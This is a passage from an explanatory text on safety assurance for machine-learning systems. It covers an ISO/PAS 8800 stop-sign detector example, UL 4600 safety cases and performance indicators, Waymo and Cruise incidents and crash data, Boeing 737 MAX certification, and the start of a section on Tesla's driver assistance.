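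Whether 0.90 is enough depends on how box fit relates to distance. The usual measure of fit is the area the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a sign 80 meters away is 25 pixels wide, and the network draws a box of the same shape, 24 pixels wide, inside the true one. The fit is (24/25)², or 0.92, which is excellent. But if the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it places the sign at 80 × 25/24, or 83.3 meters, an error nearly three times what SR3 allows.

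Hawkins asks developers to check this link by showing that a fit too poor for the mAP requirement also breaks the distance requirement. But the argument depends on the reverse, that every detection that breaks the distance requirement also lowers the score, and the 24-pixel box is a counterexample.

### British signs, German images

The detector's data came from German roads, although the car would drive on British ones. The set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign. Hawkins shows how the developers checked the images against five data requirements:

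| Data requirement | What the developers did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images resemble those from the car's camera | Compared the two cameras and found similar performance and the same resolution | German signs usually stand on the right of the road, British ones on the left |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Removed images of other signs | Removing German signs does not add missing British ones |
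| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the people who label and checked random samples | Unclear cases that labelers judge the same wrong way |
| DR4: equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed limits | The regulations define far more than 43 signs |
| DR5: every viable combination of conditions | Found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images | The number of combinations |

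The conditions in the robustness requirement have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes 74,304 combinations, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations cannot occur, but even if half were ruled out, there would be fewer than two images on average for each one left.

Simple formulas produced the synthetic fog. Generative AI produced the glare and rain, and people checked samples of its output. The verification set also contains altered images. If the same method produced the rain in both the training and verification sets, a detector that had learned the look of artificial rain would pass the test but might still fail in real rain.

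### Training the model and testing it in fog

The specification asks for measures in the architecture as well as in training. In the example, the software that prepares the images can reject those that are too dark or noisy, or that suggest the camera is damaged, and the car can then switch to a safe state. The car can also use other data, such as its GPS location, to help judge whether a reported traffic sign is likely to be real.

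The developers chose YOLO ("you only look once"), a common type of object detector. To save computing time, they started from the weights of a network that had worked in an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes. Reusing the weights weakens the link between data and model, because the truck's images also shaped the result and the five data requirements were not applied to them. The developers trained many candidates, kept those that met the requirements on a test set they had held back, and chose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. They recorded their reasons in a log.

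People outside the development team built the verification set. They added images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations known to be hard for human drivers or earlier autonomous vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Because fog is hard for the car's camera, the detector also had to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. The developers tested it with DeepCert, a method that increases a disturbance step by step and finds where the model stops meeting its requirement. The chosen model kept its mAP at 0.9 or above up to a haze level of 0.5.

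The fog branch of the assurance argument then looks like this, from claim to evidence:

| Step | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The detector is safe enough at finding stop signs where the car will drive | The safety requirements |
| Safety requirements | SR1 to SR3 are strict enough for the car | The vehicle's safety analysis |
| Model requirement | An mAP of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions satisfies SR1 to SR3 | Calculations that link box fit to distance |
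| Claim about fog | The chosen model reaches 0.90 in fog | DeepCert results |
| Evidence | The score holds up to a haze level of 0.5 | Images from a separate team |

The last step is the weakest, because it isn't clear from the example how thick a fog the haze level of 0.5 represents, or how well a human driver would do in it. Haze models usually blend each pixel with a uniform fog color. If 0.5 is the fog's share of that blend, the sign has lost half its contrast. Fog multiplies contrast by e^(−βd) over a distance d, so losing half over 80 meters means β is ln 2/80, or about 0.0087 per meter. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5% of contrast is left, which is about 3/β, or 350 meters here, a thin fog. With visibility down to 100 meters, a sign 80 meters away would have a haze level of about 0.91, far above the range in which the model met its requirement.

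Hawkins expects results like this to send developers back to earlier steps. They might collect more data, or agree with the vehicle's designers that the car won't drive in fog above a certain level. The car would then need a reliable way to measure fog.

ISO's August 2024 draft provides assurance claim points for such weak steps. Each one marks a place in the argument where the developer gives separate reasons for trusting an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A conversion from haze level to visibility would be a suitable place for one.

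The worked example stops at verification, but the specification also covers collecting data from cars on the road, evaluating the risks found in that data, retraining and reapproving the model, and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. For example, a carmaker could compare the stop-sign detector's output with a map and log each mapped sign it missed.

### The York method and the W-shaped process

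Hawkins is also the lead author of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that he and his colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, model training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for part of a safety case, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The stop-sign example follows AMLAS closely. It uses the same criteria for data (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) and the same split into development, internal test and verification sets.

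| | ISO/PAS 8800 | AMLAS | EASA's W-shaped process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI systems in series-production road vehicles, including their time in service | A learned component in any industry | A learned component in aviation |
| Asks for | Required activities and an argument written for the project | An argument built from templates | Evidence that meets numbered objectives |
| Reader | The carmaker, its customers or an assessor they choose | Whoever reviews the safety case | The aviation authority |

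The engineering is much the same in all three. Developers derive requirements for the model from the system around it, write requirements for the data, and set aside some data for people outside the development team to use in verifying the model. They also have to show that the model still works on the hardware that will run it.

Under EASA's approach, as under DO-178C, the applicant supplies evidence for set objectives, whereas an assurance argument, like a safety case, must also explain why the evidence is enough. A reviewer can therefore see where the haze result doesn't fully support the claim about fog. But the argument can leave out a topic that nobody on the project thought of, and a well-organized argument may hide the omission.

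### What could defeat the argument

An assurance argument is inductive. Its evidence makes the conclusion more likely but, unlike the proofs for ACAS Xu, doesn't guarantee it. Small doubts about each step add up, so a reviewer who is 95% sure of each of the five steps in the fog branch should be only about 77% sure of the whole branch (0.95⁵), if the doubts are independent.

A type of object missing from the data does more damage, like the reflective blankets missing from the cargo-hold images. In Britain, school crossing patrols stop traffic with a round "STOP" sign on a pole. German images would not include it, and the list of conditions covers weather, light, obstruction and damage but not signs that people carry. Suppose these signs make up 2% of the stop signs the car meets, and the detector finds all the others but none of these. Its mAP could still be as high as 0.98, and it would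 be right in about 98% of frames. It would therefore pass both SR1 and the model requirement, even though the car would fail to stop for children at a crossing.

The specification requires developers to analyze their data sets for such gaps, which again depends on someone thinking of crossing patrols. It also requires them to plan how they will learn from cars in service. This data can reveal the patrols, but a comparison with a map would not, because maps don't show where patrols are standing.

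ISO/PAS 8800 also sets no figure for how many errors are acceptable. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses in cars, and the technology changes too fast, for one document to specify in detail what process or product would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document instead gives principles that each project uses to write its own safety argument. This is reasonable, since an engine controller and a pedestrian detector need different targets, and the document does discuss the role of numerical targets. But assessors have no minimum to enforce, and a carmaker can still write a well-organized argument around a weak target.

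Other standards writers want numerical failure limits. 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, reports on a new international project that Chinese and American experts lead together. Li Bo, of China's automotive standards institute, says an automated driving system may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and developers must divide this allowance among its AI subsystems. By the 3/n rule, a carmaker could support this figure with 30,000 failure-free hours, which 100 cars driving ten hours a day would complete in a month. If ten subsystems shared the allowance equally, each would need 300,000 failure-free hours.

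The figure means little until the standard defines a failure. At that rate, a million cars each driving an hour a day would have 100 failures a day, which is tolerable only if nearly all the failures are harmless.

Assessors acknowledge some of these problems. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company that helped develop ISO/PAS 8800 and sells training in it, says that the document's requirements are not always clearly defined. TÜV SÜD, a competitor, says in a discussion of industrial machinery that few established procedures give AI test results the statistical validity that certification needs. The same difficulty applies to cars. To address it, TÜV SÜD has partnered with QuantPi, whose tests put confidence limits on a model's performance without access to its weights or training data. Such tests would strengthen the evidence about the product itself, but only for the kinds of situation that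 the testers sampled.

### What a certificate covers

Companies have been collecting certificates against ISO/PAS 8800 since early 2025. Most of these certify how a company works:

| Holder | Assessor | Date | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUNIK, a Shanghai automotive safety company | DEKRA | April 2025 | Development process for AI safety |
| Geely Auto | SGS-TÜV Saar | August 2025 | Safety process architecture |
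| Synopsys, a chip design company | SGS-TÜV Saar | March 2026 | A hardware block that encrypts data |
| Dongfeng Motor's research center | TÜV Rheinland | August 2026 | Management processes |

MUNIK (2025) announced its certificate as DEKRA's first, but the assessors' own announcements are more specific. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025), auditors reviewed Geely's work several times during the project and concluded that its new safety process fully met the requirements. The announcement mentions no model tests. TÜV Rheinland (2026) likewise certified Dongfeng's management processes, although it says that the safety evidence for AI software must include results from data sets, models, testing and operation. It offers product certification as a separate service.

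The Synopsys certificate covers a product, but that product is not a machine-learning model. According to SGS's *Neuer Maßstab für KI-Sicherheit* (2026), the block encrypts, decrypts and authenticates data on a car's internal network, and the certificate is the first for a semiconductor product. Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) reports that buyers receive a safety manual, the assurance argument and the assessment report. A carmaker can use these documents to support its argument that data reach the detector intact and on time, but they are not evidence that the detector recognizes a stop sign.

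Certificates for ISO 21448 can be just as limited. According to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026), TÜV SÜD confirmed in October 2026 that Mobileye's process for developing automatic emergency braking complies with that standard.

Publicity for car buyers can confuse certification of a development process with verification of a product. Gazzetta's *Η OMODA & JAECOO αποκτά δύο κορυφαίες διεθνείς πιστοποιήσεις Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a promotional article in Greek, says that the carmaker's ISO/PAS 8800 certificate guarantees that its driver assistance, voice control and language models are "fully verified", but also describes the certificate as one for a development framework.

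These certificates are voluntary, and the companies that issue them are not regulators. TÜV Rheinland says only that evidence structured according to ISO/PAS 8800 "may also be relevant" to product liability and to type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale. SGS-TÜV Saar, like TÜV Rheinland, helped write the specification. Its auditors therefore understand the text well, but they judge companies by rules their own colleagues helped write.

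## UL 4600 and driverless cars: a safety case kept honest by data from the road

UL 4600, the American standard for driverless vehicles, covers the whole vehicle and the maintenance, support services and infrastructure it relies on. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the AI in a vehicle, and most certificates for it cover a company's development process. Under UL 4600, the developer must write a safety case and choose measurements to take on the road that would show if part of the case is wrong.

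### What the standard leaves to the developer

The standards organization UL published the first edition of UL 4600 in April 2020 and the second in March 2022. The third, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online store still listed the third edition as the most recent.

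Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the standard's main author, told the simulation company Ansys that UL 4600 is "goal-based, not process-based". DO-178C also sets objectives, but most concern steps in development. Under UL 4600, a careful development process counts only as support for a claim about the vehicle. UL says the standard sets no pass mark and requires no particular technology.

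The requirements are in clauses 5 to 17. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers.

| Clause | Subject | What the developer might have to argue |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safety case | Every claim leads to evidence, and the assumptions are explicit |
| 6 | Risk assessment | The team has looked for hazards that arise when nothing is broken |
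| 7 | People in and around the vehicle | Passengers can get out safely when they want to |
| 8 | Autonomy functions | The sensors and learned components work throughout the ODD |
| 9 to 11 | Engineering process, dependability, data and networks | A lost radio link does not leave the car in danger |
| 12 | Verification, validation and testing | The simulator is accurate enough for the claims that depend on it |
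| 13 | Tools, off-the-shelf and legacy components | Errors in the training framework would show up in later checks |
| 14 and 15 | Lifecycle and maintenance | Technicians notice a misaligned sensor before the car leaves the depot |
| 16 | Metrics and safety performance indicators | The company would notice if a claim stopped being true |
| 17 | Assessment | Someone independent has checked that the safety case is complete |

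Each requirement has lists of prompts, which are topics the developer has to consider. Some prompts are mandatory, and the developer can omit others that do not apply. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), added a specific requirement that occupants be able to get out safely on demand.

UL 4600's prompts address a weakness of ISO/PAS 8800's assurance argument, which can omit a topic that nobody on the project thought of. Koopman explains in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that developers do not have to address every item in the standard's hundreds of pages, and that the prompts are meant to keep them from missing something important. But the lists of prompts contain only what committee members thought of. UL calls the lists non-exhaustive and describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

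### A claim about pedestrians

Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars fail to yield to a pedestrian at a crosswalk at most once per 100,000 miles. A small part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car fails to yield at most once per 100,000 miles within its ODD |
| Argument | The car yields if it detects the person in time, predicts that they will cross, and brakes early enough |
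| Evidence for detection | Test results by distance, lighting and clothing |
| Evidence for prediction | Recorded crossings that the developers did not use in training |
| Evidence for braking | Track tests on wet and dry roads with worn tires |
| Evidence for the whole car | One failure to yield in 500,000 miles with a safety driver |

The last item barely supports the claim. If the true rate were 0.95 failures per 100,000 miles, the company would expect 4.74 in 500,000 miles and would have a 5% chance of seeing one or none, so it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.95. A second failure would have raised that limit to 1.26, above the claimed rate.

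UL 4600's prompts might lead an assessor to ask about people in wheelchairs, children hidden by parked vehicles, or a camera with mud on the lens. The company must show that its evidence covers these cases, add evidence, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD). The design evidence in the safety case concerns the structure around the learned detector, such as the braking software and sensor arrangement.

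### Measurements that can prove a claim wrong

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), by Koopman and Aaron Kane, defines an SPI as "a metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim". The claim is part of the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair.

A leading indicator, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor misses, gives a warning before anyone gets hurt. A lagging indicator, such as the number of collisions, measures the harm itself. A failure to yield falls between them, because it often follows a missed detection but seldom ends in a collision.

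| Metric | Threshold | Claim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed by the camera | 2% | Camera and lidar together miss at most one in 1,000 | Leading SPI |
| Failures to yield | Four in 100,000 miles | At most one per 100,000 miles | Leading SPI for collisions |
| Collisions with pedestrians | Set from the claimed rate | Collisions stay below the claimed rate | Lagging SPI |
| Smoothness in corners | None | None | Ordinary performance metric |

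The camera's 2% threshold depends on how often the other sensor misses the same pedestrians. If lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, misses 5% of pedestrians independently of the camera, both sensors miss the same pedestrian 0.1% of the time (0.02 × 0.05). If they tend to fail together, for instance in heavy rain, 2% is too high.

Smooth cornering matters to passengers, and rough cornering might be associated with more crashes. But a measure of cornering smoothness is only a key performance indicator unless it has a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. Koopman and Kane want a strict boundary between performance indicators and safety indicators because companies tend to call any favorable number a safety indicator.

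The threshold for failures to yield allows for chance. If the true rate is one per 100,000 miles and failures are independent, the number in 100,000 miles follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The probability of four or more is

1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.019.

If the claim were true, four or more failures would occur only about 2% of the time, so reaching that threshold is strong evidence against the claim, though it doesn't disprove it. A threshold of two would give a false alarm 26% of the time.

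The same threshold usually misses moderate problems. If the car failed twice as often as claimed, there would be only a 14% chance of four or more failures in 100,000 miles. Over a million miles, the company could set the threshold at 18 failures. This would give it a 1.4% chance of a false alarm and about a 70% chance of detecting the doubled rate, but it would have to drive ten times as far before finding out.

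For rarer events, a company has to look at data from the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometers. If an incident occurs in the first 10 million, it might be the one the budget allows, since a fleet that meets the budget has about a 10% chance of at least one incident in that distance. A second would be hard to attribute to chance, since the probability of two or more is about 0.5%. No individual car can detect such a breach, which is why an SPI differs from a monitor that stops the vehicle.

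### From a breach to a new safety case

When a metric crosses its threshold, the company has to find out why the car failed and why the safety case did not account for the failure. Suppose three of the four failures to yield involved people who stepped out from behind a bus, while the safety case was based on the assumption that the car could see the whole crosswalk. The company could make the car slow down beside stopped buses and collect evidence that this works. It could also add an SPI that counts how often the car passes a stopped bus too fast to stop for someone stepping out.

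It could also raise the threshold from four failures to eight, which would remove the breach without making anyone safer. UL 4600 cannot prevent this because it does not set an acceptable level of risk, although an assessor could ask why the threshold was changed.

The loop also depends on an accurate account of what happened. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision.

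The recall fits the pattern of breach, root cause and repair. But Cruise's first crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise's staff had relied on the video instead of explaining what happened, and had trouble playing it over a poor internet connection.

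NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024. Two months later, the company admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

NHTSA could compare the reports with a video in this case, but for most events only the company has the sensor data. An SPI that a company calculates itself is therefore reliable only if the company is willing to count events against itself.

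### What companies have published

Uber's self-driving unit, one of whose test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, was the first large developer to publish the framework of a safety case. Its top claim was that its vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The supporting claims were that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, improve continuously and withstand misuse, and that the company is trustworthy. Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, bought the unit and in 2021 published its own framework with much the same structure. Aurora said it had completed the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, before it began service there in spring 2025.

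These frameworks show outsiders which topics a developer considers important, but they do not include the full evidence. A reader can see that Aurora claims its trucks fail safely but cannot check how often a truck has failed unsafely, or what rate would be too high.

According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), UL 4600 does not require the developer to show the safety case to the public or any third party, and the independent assessor may work for the developer. The assessor reports how far the safety case meets the standard without revealing the case's contents. This protects trade secrets, but it means the public usually learns of a false claim through an incident.

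### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, says it has a safety case but has not published it in full. Outsiders can use its recalls to judge how well field feedback works. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, which for a robotaxi is usually new software.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
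| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | About 3,000 | NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed |
| May 2026 | Could drive onto flooded roads with higher speed limits | About 3,800 | Waymo had paused service in parts of the South |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Similar incidents in October and November |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No permanent remedy by the end of the month |
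| November 2026 | Mishandled directions from police at intersections | 4,488 | Software updated before Waymo filed the recall |

Earlier recalls concerned poles and a towed vehicle, whose movements the software could predict wrongly, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

Waymo followed this loop on freeways, but it did not prevent further incidents. Between April and June 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones more than a dozen times. The company stopped freeway rides in May, recalled the fleet in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure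 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway.

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped its freeway rides elsewhere too (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard". Before lifting the ban, it wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

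None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or injury, so a count of crashes would not have revealed the problem. An SPI tied to the claim "the car does not enter closed lanes" would have revealed it in October. Outsiders don't know whether Waymo had such an indicator, or what threshold it used. Either way, its cars stayed on the freeways through at least eight incidents after the June remedy.

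NHTSA is also examining nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the late-2025 software update for the school bus recall worked, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. If the fix involves retraining a neural network, engineers have to test it on enough buses, in enough positions, to show that the behavior has changed.

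Keeping cars off freeways is a legitimate way to repair a safety case, because it limits the operational design domain (ODD) to conditions where the claims still hold. It also prevents cars from entering closed freeway lanes more reliably than new software would.

### Waymo's crash rates

Federal crash reports provide the other main source of field data. Under a Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in 2021, companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA intended the order mainly for finding defects and enforcing recalls, and companies do not have to report how many miles they drive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

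Waymo uses these crash reports, with police records for the most severe cases, to compare its cars with human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, made a separate comparison with data from 2021 to 2024, judging which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports the institute's rates.

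| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Likely to be reported to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

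The estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes remains large even though it rests on few events. The published difference implies that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction would still be about 85% at the unfavorable end. This interval leaves out uncertainty in the human benchmark. Because the benchmark counts vehicles in crashes, Waymo must do the same. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the number of human crashes, rather than the number of vehicles in them, by miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe.

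IIHS reached the same general conclusion as Waymo by a different method. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and events that weren't real crashes. That left 736 public-road crashes across all companies, of which they judged only 22% serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

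These comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles to include, so its favorable figures do not cover the driving that the DMV acted on in November. Waymo's human benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and does not adjust for the time of day. That makes sense for measuring the effect on current traffic, but a benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat.

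The crash rates, at least as published, are not SPIs in Koopman and Kane's sense. Waymo says the comparison does not establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that before release, through its safety framework and safety case, and uses the data afterward to check those decisions. The public can see the metric but not the claim or threshold needed to tell whether a decision was wrong.

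### What an average leaves out

Koopman is among the critics of these figures. In a reply to a reader on his newsletter, he called Waymo's claims overstated and said that it will be years before anyone knows how safe robotaxis are at scale. In the meantime, he expects society to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that "safer than a human driver" is too simple a test, because a comparable human baseline is hard to find and a lower total risk can hide a transfer of risk from one group of people to another.

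If robotaxis prevented ten injuries to car passengers but caused three to children leaving school buses, seven fewer people would be hurt, but the children would be worse off and would have gained nothing from the change. Waymo's data do not show such a transfer of harm to pedestrians as a whole, since injury crashes involving them were 93% below the benchmark. But that figure would be slow to reveal a danger at school buses, because a car can pass many stopped buses before it hits a child. An SPI that tracks how often cars pass stopped school buses is better suited to this problem than any average.

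Judging each incident separately could keep a safer technology off the road, which is a serious concern if Waymo's advantage is anywhere near as large as it appears in the data. But a regulator can consider both averages and individual incidents. It can accept that Waymo's cars prevent many injuries on city streets and still ban them from freeways until they recognize a closed lane.

Impact NYC claims, in a report quoted by Miller in his newsletter Changing Lanes, that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious and fatal ones. Miller thinks this is wrong. Waymo's own comparison includes only about three serious crashes, so one more would raise its rate by a third, and the result also depends heavily on how a serious injury is defined.

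### Late, sparse and partly out of date

Field data arrive after people have been exposed to the risk. Leading indicators shorten the delay, but they still record a failure only after the software has met the difficult situation on a real road. A software fault is also present in every car at once, unlike a bad human driver, who affects one car. Both of the November recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles.

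The data are still too sparse to show whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths. American roads had 36,640 deaths last year, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, even a fleet with no deaths in 271 million miles would show only that its rate was below about 1.1, the national average. Koopman told the magazine that Waymo would need a billion miles. Over that distance, a fleet with the average death rate would have about eleven deaths, and less than a 4% chance of five or fewer. The national average includes freeways and rural roads, so a fair comparison for city streets would need a different rate.

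New software makes part of the driving record obsolete. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, partly because splitting them would leave too few for statistics. To show that the latest release alone has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, who have 0.21 per million miles, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. To show that it is no worse than earlier releases, which have about 0.011 per million, Waymo would need some 270 million miles without one, as many as it has driven in its history. The evidence that a new release is safe therefore comes mainly from simulation, regression tests and an argument about what the update could have changed, and the older miles count as evidence only to the extent that this argument is correct.

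## Boeing's 737 MAX and Tesla's driver assistance: who checks the maker's evidence

Under UL 4600, the assessor who checks a developer's safety case may be one of the developer's own employees, while other systems give the job to other people. The usefulness of a test report or signed review depends on whether its reader knows enough to spot an error and is free to report it.

| Arrangement | Who reads the evidence | When | Example |
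|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by an authority | Government engineers, or a laboratory that the authority appoints | Before sale | Cars in the EU |
| Delegated certification | The maker's own staff, acting on the authority's behalf | Before sale | Much of an American airliner |
| Self-certification | The maker, and the authority only if it suspects a problem | Before sale by the maker, afterwards by the authority | Cars in the United States |
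| Independent assessment | A company or separate department that the maker chooses | When the maker asks for it | Certificates against ISO/PAS 8800 |

The Boeing 737 MAX went through delegated certification. Tesla's driver assistance has gone through both self-certification and approval by an authority.

### What Boeing changed, and who knew

The engines of the 737 MAX are larger and sit further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to lift the nose in some steep maneuvers. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS is conventional software with written requirements and readable code.

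Boeing widened the function during development. The angle of attack in the table is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

| | First design | Design from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High | High and low |
| Trigger | High angle of attack and high g-force | High angle of attack alone |
| Largest tail movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in an extreme maneuver. Both ratings assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within a few seconds. According to the 2020 report of the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

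The FAA's guidance does not accept a design in which a single failure can be catastrophic, so a catastrophic rating would have prevented Boeing from letting MCAS rely on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Under the lower ratings, Boeing could do this, although the aircraft has two sensors.

Since 2009, Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which the company selects and manages the employees who make findings for the FAA. Before that, the FAA appointed such people individually, and they reported to its engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees at the time of the MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had a few dozen staff. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX program's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

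The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the larger tail movement, but that key certification engineers and the people who decide on pilot training did not. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false reading, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never overpower the pilot's controls.

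The software did what its requirements specified, which fits Rushby's observation that flight software failures come from requirements. The Indonesian investigators listed the assumption about pilots, the single sensor and the missing manual entry among nine contributing factors. A panel of international regulators concluded that the FAA could not assess MCAS as a whole, partly because Boeing's documents described it in fragments.

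Pressure on the delegated staff was part of the problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure. But delegation does not explain everything. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and an FAA engineer would have been as easy to deceive as a Boeing one. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the Transportation Department to review the FAA's certification process defended delegation, arguing that the FAA could not do the work without it.

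A single page about MCAS would have been enough to raise the alarm, because anyone who saw "one sensor", "2.5 degrees" and "may activate again" together could have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. A reviewer of a neural network has no such page, so a gap between what the maker knows and what the authority knows would be harder to notice.

### What Congress changed

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Its main changes to delegation were these:

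- The FAA approves the individual members of a manufacturer's delegated unit and assigns its own advisers to them.
- The law forbids manufacturers to interfere with the unit's work, and sets civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that moves the flight controls without the pilot's direct command.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots behind a critical system before it delegates findings about that system.
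- Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks across the company.

The fourth change directly addresses the ten-second simulator test. The disclosure duty still depends on the manufacturer's honesty, though a penalty encourages it. The Act also ordered an expert review of Boeing. In February 2024 the reviewers reported that Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit but that managers could still retaliate against its members. They made 53 recommendations.

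### Tesla in the United States: sell first, investigate later

Tesla sells its driver assistance system in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The system uses neural networks to turn camera images into steering, braking and acceleration. The driver must watch the road and is responsible for the car.

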